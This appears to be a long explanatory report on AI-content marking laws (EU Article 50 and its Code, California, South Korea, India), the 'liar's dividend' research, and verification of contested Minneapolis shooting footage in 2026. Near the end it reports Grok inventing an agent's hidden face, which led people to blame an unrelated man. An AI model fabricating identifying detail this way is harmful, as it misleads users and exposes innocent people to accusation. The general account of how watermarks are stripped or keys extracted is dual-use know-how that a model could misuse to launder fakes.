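The marking duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged, so software that brightens a photograph would normally be exempt. Both duties also have exceptions for uses that the law authorizes for fighting crime.

A deepfake in an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet these conditions, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026).

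Another exception, which matters more for forgery, is that the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A private citizen who fakes a video of the mayor may therefore have no duty under Article 50 to label it, although other laws, such as defamation law, may still apply.

The maximum fine for a missing mark or label is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The 7% maximum given in some Chinese reports applies to a separate ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent (凤凰网, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

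The duties have applied since August 2, 2026, but some providers had longer to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, added Article 111(4) to give providers of systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to meet the marking duty. Providers of new systems had no grace period. Deployers had none either, and had to label deepfakes from August 2 regardless of the system's age, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

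The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Poland's authority, the first to be fully set up, began work on October 28.

### What the Code requires

Under Article 50, marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted and the Commission published in final form on June 10 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

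The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) starts from the view that no single kind of mark currently meets all four requirements. Companies that sign it must therefore put at least two on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: signed metadata and, in case someone strips that, a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs neither. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

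Signatories must also provide a free detector for their own marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers or researchers. It may restrict its detector for plain text to experts like these, because the results are less reliable. If a company closes, it must hand its detector to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

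By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can build a shared detector, agree on a common way to send queries to one another's detectors, or add a public "signpost" to each file that identifies the right detector. Any of these would have helped people checking the hoax photograph of Mitch McConnell, because they had to know which company's tool to try.

Deployers who sign the Code label deepfakes with an icon that contains the letters "AI" and must be noticeable without a click. An audio deepfake must begin with a spoken disclaimer or another recognizable sound.

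The Code's main weakness is its testing requirements. Marks should survive cropping, compression and even being filmed off a screen, and companies must also test them against deliberate removal and copying. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Until recognized benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks. Authorities can review the results, but they will find it hard to compare one company's 95% detection rate with another's.

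### Who signed

By November 18, 266 organizations had signed, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed as providers. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

The list did not include Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, xAI or the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. That doesn't show that they refused, since the Code is still open for signature. Meta signed this Code, although it had openly refused to sign an earlier EU code on general-purpose AI models. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta described the earlier code as restricting innovation.

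Article 50 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Those that don't sign must convince the authorities case by case that their own methods are adequate. Signatories can cite the Code instead, but according to the amending regulation, following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

Some companies that have not signed the Code of Practice may still use the same marks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple among the partners working with Google on transparency tools such as SynthID.

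### Watermarked writing

The law has changed practice most for text, which few companies watermarked before. In December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that add a text watermark, including some released before the duty began. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users of the new Claude models can't turn the watermark off. But on six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much word choice varies.

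A watermark can influence which words a model picks without making its writing worse, although critics object that it must. In the simplified watermark from the previous section, the model draws two words and the key determines which one is used. Suppose the model would normally write "grey" 60% of the time and "overcast" 40%. Both draws are "grey" 36% of the time, and they differ 48% of the time. Over many sentences, the key selects each word in half of the cases where they differ, so "grey" appears 36% + 24%, or 60%, of the time, the same as without the watermark.

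The critics have a point about repeated requests. In this simplified version, the key always ranks the same candidate first after the same few words. If that candidate is "grey", the model writes "grey" whenever at least one of the two draws produces it, which is 84% of the time. A thousand answers to one question could therefore become more alike, even if each reads well.

The published tests mostly concern single answers. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in how often those users gave answers a thumbs up or down. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

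Kalina Bontcheva, one of the experts who led the drafting of the Code, concedes that marking lowers the quality of very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarizes her reply to the critics in Euractiv, which says that the drafters therefore settled on a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with major providers. She and the companies all have a stake in the answer, but the evidence so far suggests that marking does not make text worse for an ordinary reader.

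### Services that comply and models that don't

The marking duty may change little for the big image generators, since nearly all the files in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test already had a machine-readable mark. The duty to provide detectors could matter more, because many companies still seemed to have none in August.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 50. However, the marking duty applies to providers of AI systems, meaning finished products, not to someone who publishes only a model. A company that builds an image app on an open-weight model must mark the app's pictures, but someone who runs the same model at home can often delete the few lines of code that add the watermark.

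One answer is to train the watermark into the model's weights, so that the user has no separate watermarking step to delete. The first draft of the Code suggested such marks for open-weight models (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2025). In April, WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on these models. The final Code only encourages developers to put watermarks in the model. Developers who release a model under an open-source license need only advise users, in the documentation, not to remove its metadata marks.

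The Code also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys when a system runs on the user's own computer. This is realistic, because a determined user could probably extract the key anyway. But anyone who extracted the key could sign a genuine video of the mayor as AI-generated, which is another way to carry out the reversal attack.

A forger who ignores the law can choose a tool that adds no marks, but the duty could still make an unflagged video more likely to be genuine. In the example of the accused mayors, with 50 genuine videos and 225 fakes, that chance was 29% when half the fakes came from generators that add a watermark. If the law raises the share of fakes from such generators to 80%, and 90% of the watermarks still survive, the detector finds 162 fakes and misses 63. An unflagged video then has a 44% chance of being genuine.

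This assumes that forgers keep using the same tools. If they all switched to unmarked models, the chance would fall back to 18%. Even if only the most careful forgers switch, the law may help them a little, because viewers who know that most AI videos carry a mark will be more inclined to believe a video without one.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports a related objection from Microsoft. In the study by Young and colleagues, the company's researchers warn that some legal requirements are technically impossible to meet. Amateurs can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. The researchers also fear that releasing unreliable systems too soon would discredit the whole approach, and they want legal requirements to increase as the technology improves.

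This is too strict a reading of the law. The EU requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible, so a provider doesn't necessarily break the law when someone removes a watermark. Microsoft itself signed the Code. The objection is more useful as a warning to voters and judges who might assume that an unmarked video is real.

Hany Farid told MIT Technology Review that if the whole industry adopted the Microsoft study's proposals, deceiving the public would become "significantly harder", though skilled people and governments could still get around them. The same reasoning supports the EU's duty. Many fakes come from people who use a convenient free tool and never think about watermarks, as the maker of the McConnell picture apparently did. The law could expose many of these fakes, even if intelligence agencies could still evade it.

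### California, South Korea and India

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026. It requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible label and a free detector. Unlike the EU's rules, it doesn't cover text. Its disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but, as in the EU, only as far as technically feasible.

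California's Assembly Bill 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, goes further than the EU on platforms and recording devices, two places where the chain of provenance tends to break. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, tell users when it is there and not knowingly strip it. The EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must let users add such data to what they record. If many people do, and platforms preserve it, more genuine pictures will still carry provenance data when they reach viewers, and its absence will start to give viewers some reason to doubt a picture.

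The amendment also addresses open models. From 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly host any that lack the required disclosures. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it can't remove copies that people already have.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Providers must disclose that content is AI-generated, and must make this clear to viewers when the content could pass for real. Other output may carry a mark that only machines can read, if the provider also tells the user. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

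India gives platforms more of the responsibility. Under rules in force since February 20, 2026, services that generate synthetic audio or images must label them prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer. A forger can lie, so verification still depends on finding a mark or on forensic detection.

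## False claims that real evidence is fake

The laws on marking AI output target people who pass off fakes as real, so they don't address a guilty mayor who claims a genuine video is fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit he could gain from this lie.

Most of the harms that *Deep Fakes* lists require somebody to believe a fake, but the liar's dividend requires only an audience that knows how good fakes can be. News stories about deepfakes and school lessons on spotting them teach people that a convincing video may be false, which helps someone caught on a real video claim that it is fake. *Deep Fakes* therefore concludes that the liar's dividend grows as efforts to educate the public about fakes succeed.

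The mayor could also fabricate evidence, such as a video of himself at a restaurant across town that evening. Chesney and Citron consider this risky because an expert might expose the fake. Calling the genuine video a deepfake takes one sentence and gives experts nothing new to examine.

They also expected people who already sided with the accused to welcome the excuse. These were still predictions in 2018, and the first experimental results came several years later.

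### Five experiments with real scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. About 3,500 participants watched a clip of roughly ten seconds, and the rest read about the remark.

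In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation or the video was a deepfake. The researchers wrote two versions because they thought the claim could work in two ways.

One version was meant to create uncertainty. It was modeled on a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days". People who conclude that they can't know what happened may stop holding the scandal against the politician. The other version was meant to rally supporters by blaming the politician's enemies, as the American mayor Jim Fouts did when he accused opponents of releasing "phony tapes" of him. Supporters may accept such an excuse without thinking hard about whether it is true.

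Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

When the scandal was reported in writing, both versions of the false claim raised the score compared with silence. Creating uncertainty raised it by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and rallying supporters by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false claim.

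The researchers had expected the attack on opponents to raise support mainly among people from the politician's own party. It raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in that group, but also by 0.17 among people from the other party.

The claims mostly failed when the evidence was video. Claims meant to create uncertainty gained nothing in either of the two experiments that tested video. Claims meant to rally supporters gained nothing in February 2021 but gained 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

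This fits Rini's view that recordings act as a backstop for testimony. A politician can contradict a written report of a remark with his own word, but in 2021 and 2022 a video still seemed to settle for most viewers whether he had made it. Part of the difference between text and video may come from the wording of the denials, though. The politician only had to say that the written story was false, but he had to say that somebody had fabricated the video, which is a bigger claim.

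Another of the experiments used only written reports, with 2,996 people, and compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the uncertainty claim than after the apology. It was about 0.05 higher after the plain denial than after the apology, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of denial.

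These results weaken the case that deepfakes have given liars a new advantage. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars today may gain no more than liars always did. They also suggest that a plain denial may work better now than before, because people hear it with fake news in mind. Testing this would require a comparison with results from before people worried about fakes, and nobody can run that experiment now.

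### A German experiment with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found that a false deepfake claim can work against video after all. They published the paper in 2026 but ran the experiment in early 2024.

Researchers showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of an American state politician, either a Texas Republican or a Connecticut Democrat, slurring words during a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the clip a deepfake.

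People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the clip was fake.

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, ten times the gap in support between the uncertainty claim and the apology in the American experiment. But a politician who apologizes for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so much of the gap may come from the harm the apology did rather than any benefit of the lie. This experiment can't separate the two because every group saw a response.

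The American video experiments compared false deepfake claims with silence but never with an apology, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A false deepfake claim could work no better than silence and still work much better than an apology.

Other differences probably helped the lie succeed in Germany. Participants didn't know the politicians, the speech was in a foreign language, and slurred words have more possible explanations than an offensive remark. Grohmann and colleagues also point out that participants found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before.

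The public may also have become more aware of deepfakes. The share of the American participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. In a 2024 commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Schiff and colleagues suggested that false claims that real evidence is a deepfake might work better as awareness grows.

Their data only partly support this. If awareness were the cause, the claim designed to create uncertainty should have improved most, but it still did not help against video in 2022. Only the attack on opponents improved, and that experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger. It also used a different supplier of participants than before.

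The German data contain a better sign of change. People who read the Texan politician's apology for what the clip showed still weren't sure that the clip was real. They rated it 4.1 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant undecided. The researchers had given them a definition of deepfakes before asking, which may have made them more suspicious.

The differences in design are enough to explain the conflicting results. Repeating the 2021 experiment with the same clips would show whether the public has changed too.

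### When a fact-checker makes the accusation

In both of these studies, the person who called the evidence fake had an obvious reason to lie. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested an accusation that seemed to come from a neutral party. They showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European commissioner, spoke about the EU's climate plans. Some participants then read a fake fact-check. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and the other said it was a deepfake made by the climate lobby.

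Fact-checks that called the video inaccurate and fact-checks that called it a deepfake reduced its credibility by similar amounts. In a small pretest, average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the claim that it was a deepfake. In the main study, the effect was still there three days later. Support for the climate plans did not change.

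Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it did just as much damage. People who considered climate change urgent lowered their opinion of the video most, although they had the least reason to want it discredited. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that these people may care more about getting the facts right.

Two groups gave the video significantly different ratings before either had read an accusation, so chance may explain part of the other differences.

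Hameleers and Marquart submitted their paper in November 2022, the month of the last American experiments, so a later rise in awareness can't explain their result. The fact-checker's apparent neutrality might explain it. The studies also measured different outcomes, with the Dutch one measuring belief in the video and the American one mainly measuring support for the politician. Still, the mayor might do better to have a friend pose as a fact-checker than to deny the video himself.

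### Why the tactic may limit itself

The more often guilty people deny genuine videos, the less anyone can learn from a denial. Suppose that innocent mayors always deny a video and guilty ones do so 20% of the time. An innocent mayor is then five times as likely as a guilty one to deny the video (1 ÷ 0.2). If guilty mayors deny it 90% of the time, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9).

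In the earlier example with cheap fakes, 225 innocent mayors faced fake videos and 50 guilty mayors faced genuine ones, so 18% of the mayors in the videos were guilty. Suppose every innocent mayor says the video is fake. If 20% of the guilty mayors say the same, 10 of the 235 mayors who deny it are guilty, or 4%. If 90% of the guilty mayors deny it, 45 of 270 are guilty, or 17%, which is so close to the original 18% that a denial tells viewers almost nothing.

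Guilty mayors have good reason to deny more often, because every innocent mayor denies and silence therefore amounts to a confession. But each false denial that comes to light makes the next one a little less believable.

This limits how persuasive denials are, but not how common they become. If innocent people always deny, the ratio can't fall below 1, so a denial never makes a guilty mayor look worse than silence would. He may as well deny, even when hardly anyone believes denials.

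This harms innocent mayors, because a truthful denial that used to have a ratio of 5 now has a ratio of 1.1. They need other evidence, and Chesney and Citron foresaw a market for alibi services that would record a customer's whole life, with a great loss of privacy. Even convincing everyone that a video is fake may not fully protect a mayor's reputation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported in May 2026 on an experiment in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized they were fake, though most of the damage faded within a week.

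Guilty people might deny real evidence less often if they were worse off when caught lying. Suppose a guilty mayor gains 10 points of support if his denial succeeds and loses 20 if it is exposed. On average, denying then helps him only if the chance of exposure is below one in three.

Schiff and colleagues found little sign that politicians lose support when they are caught making such claims. In one experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's false claim. Their support fell to about the same level as when the politician stayed silent, but not below it. This was a weak test, because the false claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations. But if the result holds, politicians risk no more support by lying than by staying silent.

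The calculation also applies only to people who change their minds about the facts. In three of the American experiments, false claims had no significant effect on belief in the scandal, although they often raised support for the politician. In a fourth, which asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In the German experiment, suspicion of the clip accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Some voters may prefer a politician who fights back, and they could continue to do so no matter how much credibility the excuse loses.

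*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* measures the liar's dividend differently, as the probability a careful viewer assigns to a genuine, unsigned recording being fake. Cheap fakes raised that probability from 8% to 82% for the mayor's video. The guilty mayor benefits from this increase before he denies anything, and his denial adds far less.

Watermark detectors make it harder to dismiss real evidence as fake, because they expose some of the actual fakes. Digital signatures prevent signed recordings from being plausibly dismissed, provided that forgers can't get signatures too, but they make unsigned recordings easier to dismiss.

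### Public denials since 2025

On September 1, 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag out of a second-floor White House window. A White House official attributed it to a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while Donald Trump was away (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hours later, Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows don't open. He made these remarks at his first public appearance in nearly a week, after rumors about his health (Smith, 2025).

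Trump's own staff had already answered the question, and they had no obvious reason to invent a story that contradicted him. The Durango Herald quotes Trump as adding that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". He may have been joking, but anyone who takes the remark seriously should give his later denials almost no weight as evidence, since he would be about as likely to make them whether they were true or false.

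Trump made several more such claims on March 15, 2026, during the war with Iran. In one, he said that the "kamikaze boats" Iran had shown did not exist. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reports that Reuters had verified images of explosive-laden Iranian boats appearing to attack two fuel tankers, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra. At least one crew member died.

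Trump also said that images of 250,000 people at a rally for Iran's new supreme leader were "totally AI generated" and that the rally never happened. Reuters and other news organizations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after the leader's appointment, but a brief search by Reuters found no Western report that gave that figure. Trump didn't identify the images he meant, so nobody could check them. The published photographs show that crowds gathered, but they don't establish that every image in circulation was real.

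A vague accusation of fakery is safer for the accuser than a specific one. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't specify any. He may well have been right, since fakes often circulate alongside genuine footage of such events. But fact-checkers can't test a claim about unspecified images, and it casts doubt on the genuine ones too.

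People who don't appear in a recording also call it fake. In March 2026, a user of the social network Threads claimed that AI had generated the crowd behind Trump at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, because the crowd didn't appear on the phones that audience members were holding up. In *Crowd Behind Trump At Kentucky Rally Was NOT AI-Generated*, Payne (2026) found that the phones were filming from a different angle than the television camera and showed the white wall above the crowd.

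In September, users of X wrote a correction that called a genuine video of the actor Mel Gibson fake. In the video, he criticized California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the recording to its first upload in the summer of 2025 and ran it through six detection tools, which all rated it real. The press had also covered his remarks, and that coverage is probably better evidence than the six tools, which may all make the same mistake.

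### The effect outside experiments

Cases like these can't show how often the tactic works. When a denial succeeds, people believe the recording was fake, or are at least unsure, so the denial is rarely documented as a lie. The documented cases also involve famous people, whose claims could be contradicted by their staff, the press or other footage. A small-town mayor filmed once, by a single clerk, is much less likely to be caught.

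The cases also don't show what difference a denial made, because nobody knows how many people would have believed the window video if Trump had said nothing. Experiments can compare belief with and without a denial, but the ones described here used invented responses to minor scandals and followed participants for three days at most.

Surveys can measure how many people doubt a genuine recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines real footage of Hmedti, who leads one side in Sudan's civil war. Many people had dismissed the footage as AI-generated, and only 52.6% of the 378 people who watched it for the survey believed it was real. In the experiment described earlier on speeches by Trump and Biden, participants wrongly rejected just 14% of the real speeches.

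The rumors about Hmedti can't explain all of that difference, because the recordings and circumstances also differed greatly between the two groups. The Sudanese study attributes the public's reaction mainly to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. People who wanted Hmedti gone may have doubted the footage even without the rumors.

A denial can also have effects that surveys of belief don't measure. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that a claim of fakery in court can cause delays and expensive disputes between experts even if the judges reject it. The day before Trump's remarks about Iran, the head of the US broadcasting regulator threatened to revoke the licenses of stations that didn't "correct course" in their coverage. A station under such pressure might drop genuine footage without doubting that it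 was real.

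## Minneapolis, January 2026: checking contested footage

In January 2026, federal agents shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis during a crackdown on illegal immigration. On January 7, Jonathan Ross, an officer with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot Renee Good in her car. On January 24, Border Patrol agents shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in the street. Bystanders filmed both shootings, and officials soon described both victims as attackers.

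Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said Pretti had "approached" officers with a handgun and "reacted violently" when they tried to disarm him. Gregory Bovino, who ran the Border Patrol's operations, said Pretti had wanted to "massacre law enforcement". Their accounts didn't match the bystanders' footage, though neither seems to have called it fake. Meanwhile, AI-altered pictures of both shootings spread on the same platforms as the real videos. News organizations had to work out which pictures were genuine and what the genuine ones showed.

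### From the first upload to a timeline

Reporters start by saving a copy of everything, because people delete posts and platforms strip metadata. Then they look for each clip's earliest upload, since later copies may be missing their opening seconds, falsely captioned or processed with an AI tool. Brenna Smith of The Wall Street Journal explains in Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal unmasked the official* that she searched Facebook, X, Telegram and Reddit for videos of Pretti's death, and used reverse image search to find other copies. The footage was easy to find, but learning who had posted it first was much harder.

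Next, reporters try to reach the person who filmed. Smith calls this the gold standard, especially for working out the timing. A witness may still have the original file and can explain where they stood and what happened before they pressed record. In Minneapolis this was difficult because the few witnesses had just watched a man die, and every newsroom wanted to talk to them.

Reporters confirm the location by matching shopfronts, road markings and utility poles with satellite pictures and street-level photographs. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) also recommends checking the time of day against the angle of the shadows. Smith's colleague Jack Gillum went through police radio traffic to find out when someone called the medics.

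Reporters can then synchronize the clips. At the Minnesota Star Tribune, Amanda Anderson did this using the gunshots. Each shot makes a sharp spike in the audio, and an editor slides two clips along a timeline until their spikes line up. Sound takes about 0.06 seconds to cross a 20-meter street, so the timing of clips filmed from opposite sidewalks should match to within about two frames.

*A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti* (Vinick, Looft and colleagues, 2026), published by ABC News, uses six verified videos to reconstruct the shooting second by second. At 9:01:13 a.m., an officer appears to take a gun from Pretti's waist while others hold him down. The first shot comes at 9:01:14. Robert Maher, an audio forensics specialist at Montana State University, counted ten shots in less than five seconds.

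Finally, reporters compare the footage with each official claim. Pretti had a gun, and the city's police chief said he had a permit to carry it. But CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting at odds with official* (2026) found that videos from before the shooting show him holding a phone, with no gun in his hands. An officer in a gray jacket later reached into the struggle empty-handed and came out with a gun. The videos confirm that Pretti was armed but contradict the suggestion that he approached officers with a weapon in his hand.

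The videos don't show what the agents who fired believed. Mark Scheffler, who leads the visual investigations team at The New York Times, writes in *How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials* (2026) that his team often can't say why someone did something. He also describes having several people check the same footage, so that one person's expectations don't determine what everyone sees.

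Newsrooms didn't always agree about the footage. The Times saw two officers firing, while CBS News thought the videos didn't make clear how many had fired. A report to Congress three days after the shooting confirmed that two agents had fired.

### Why unconnected cameras are hard to forge together

Faking one clip is easy. Alex Mahadevan, who wrote GIJN's article, used Sora to make a realistic doorbell video of a masked intruder in a few minutes. But the Times relied on six bystander videos of Pretti's death, plus about a dozen that showed what happened before and after.

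As with the videos of the mayor, six clips are strong evidence only if no single forger could have made them all, so reporters spend a long time finding out who filmed each one.

One person with a video generator might produce six clips that agree with one another, but could not control what other people on the street were filming. If someone had posted a fake that morning in which Pretti drew his gun, it would have had to match the officers' positions, the passing cars and the spacing of ten shots in genuine clips that the forger had not seen. For the first couple of hours after Smith started work, her team had mainly seen the officers' backs from across the street. Then the closest recording came in, filmed by a bystander named Stella Carson.

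A forger who waited for the genuine clips could copy their sound and everyone's positions, but couldn't change much, because a fake that put a gun in Pretti's hand would conflict with all of them. The forger could invent more at moments when at most one camera had a clear view. A detail in a single clip therefore deserves more suspicion than one that several cameras recorded. Three cameras, for example, recorded the officer coming away with Pretti's gun.

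The Star Tribune was just as careful about gaps in genuine footage. Its reporters thought they could track Ross as he left the scene after shooting Good, because they recognized his haircut in several videos. But they lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they didn't report it.

Evidence from outside the videos supported the reconstruction of Pretti's death. In a sworn statement quoted by CBS News, a pediatrician who watched from her apartment said she did not see him attack the agents or brandish a weapon. She remembered six or seven shots, but the recordings contain ten. Honest witnesses often make mistakes like this, and someone who had based her statement on the videos would probably have given the right number.

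Bustillo (2026), in *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death*, reports that the government's own preliminary review also contradicted the administration's first account. According to CBS News, the report to Congress didn't mention Pretti reaching for his gun. Customs and Border Protection, whose agents had fired, would surely have mentioned it if it had evidence that he did.

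The European Broadcasting Union's *Video verification at the heart of the U.S. 'inflection point'* says its members separately verified multiple clips of Pretti filming with his phone. The Associated Press's *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026) reports that, nine months later, no footage had emerged of him brandishing a weapon or attacking agents in the moments before his death.

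The same kind of checking also confirmed footage that was awkward for Pretti's supporters. After his death, videos appeared of a confrontation between him and federal officers 11 days earlier. Snopes' *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers* found them genuine. His family and their lawyer confirmed this, although they had little to gain from it.

### What the videos of Renee Good left open

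The footage of Good's death was genuine too, but it settled less. Donald Trump wrote that she "ran over the ICE Officer". Two days after the shooting, the website Alpha News published a video from Ross's phone, and news organizations disagreed about what it showed.

Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* reports that Ross and the car appear to make contact as Good pulls away, but Reuters could not determine exactly how it happened. CNN's *Cell phone footage raises new questions about ICE agent's tactics*, by Devine, Bordeaux and colleagues, says the phone's angle doesn't capture any contact. Broome Advertiser's *The ICE agent's mobile phone video* also concludes that the clip doesn't show whether the car touched him.

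There is more agreement about the shots. Reuters found that Ross was in front of the moving car when he drew his gun. He fired through the windshield about a second later, as the car moved past him, and then twice into the driver's side. The Washington Post had found from other footage that the car moved toward him, and that he fired at least two of the three shots from the side.

The government also said Good had been blocking the officers. Her car was stopped across part of the street, but CNN's footage shows several vehicles driving around it, including one that Ross drove.

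It therefore remains disputed whether the car hit Ross and whether he had good reason to fear for his life. Two policing experts told Reuters that his actions needed further review. Good's family sued the government in October, according to the Associated Press' *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing* (2026), so a court may have to consider Ross's actions.

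### Pictures that AI made sharper and less accurate

Some of the most misleading pictures began as real footage. "Enhancement" software sharpens a blurry picture, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. Instead, it adds plausible detail based on the pictures it was trained on. If a few dark pixels appear in a man's hand, the software may turn them into a phone or a gun.

Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-enhanced image of ICE encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) traced a widely shared picture to a frame 1 minute and 3 seconds into a video from Drop Site News. Lead Stories laid the picture over the original frame and found that the AI version was missing the head and hands of the agent kneeling beside Pretti.

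US Senator Dick Durbin condemned the killings in a Senate floor speech on January 29, during which he displayed an AI-enhanced picture that showed an agent without a head. *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026) quotes his office's admission that staff had not realized the picture had been altered. The picture also led some people to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon, so it misled both his defenders and his critics.

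PolitiFact checked an AI image that appeared to show Pretti with a handgun in his right hand. Genuine footage from every angle showed a phone instead. A social media account had posted the image in response to statements about the shooting by two senior officials, Stephen Miller and Pam Bondi.

After Good's death, users of X asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from pictures of the agent who shot her. Grok made up the hidden part of his face. Some people then blamed an unrelated man named Steve Grove. PolitiFact reports that Meta removed Grove's personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

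News organizations made similar mistakes. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *MS NOW Admits to Airing AI-Enhanced Image of Alex Pretti* (2026), the television channel MS NOW broadcast an AI-altered portrait that made Pretti look more attractive, without disclosing the alteration.

The government had damaged its own credibility on January 22, two days before Pretti's death, when the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that showed her in tears. She had not been crying, according to the Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026). Gemini later gave contradictory answers about the same image. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* quotes an official answering the criticism with "The memes will continue". On January 23, Levy Armstrong released her own video of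 the arrest, according to Associated Press (2026).

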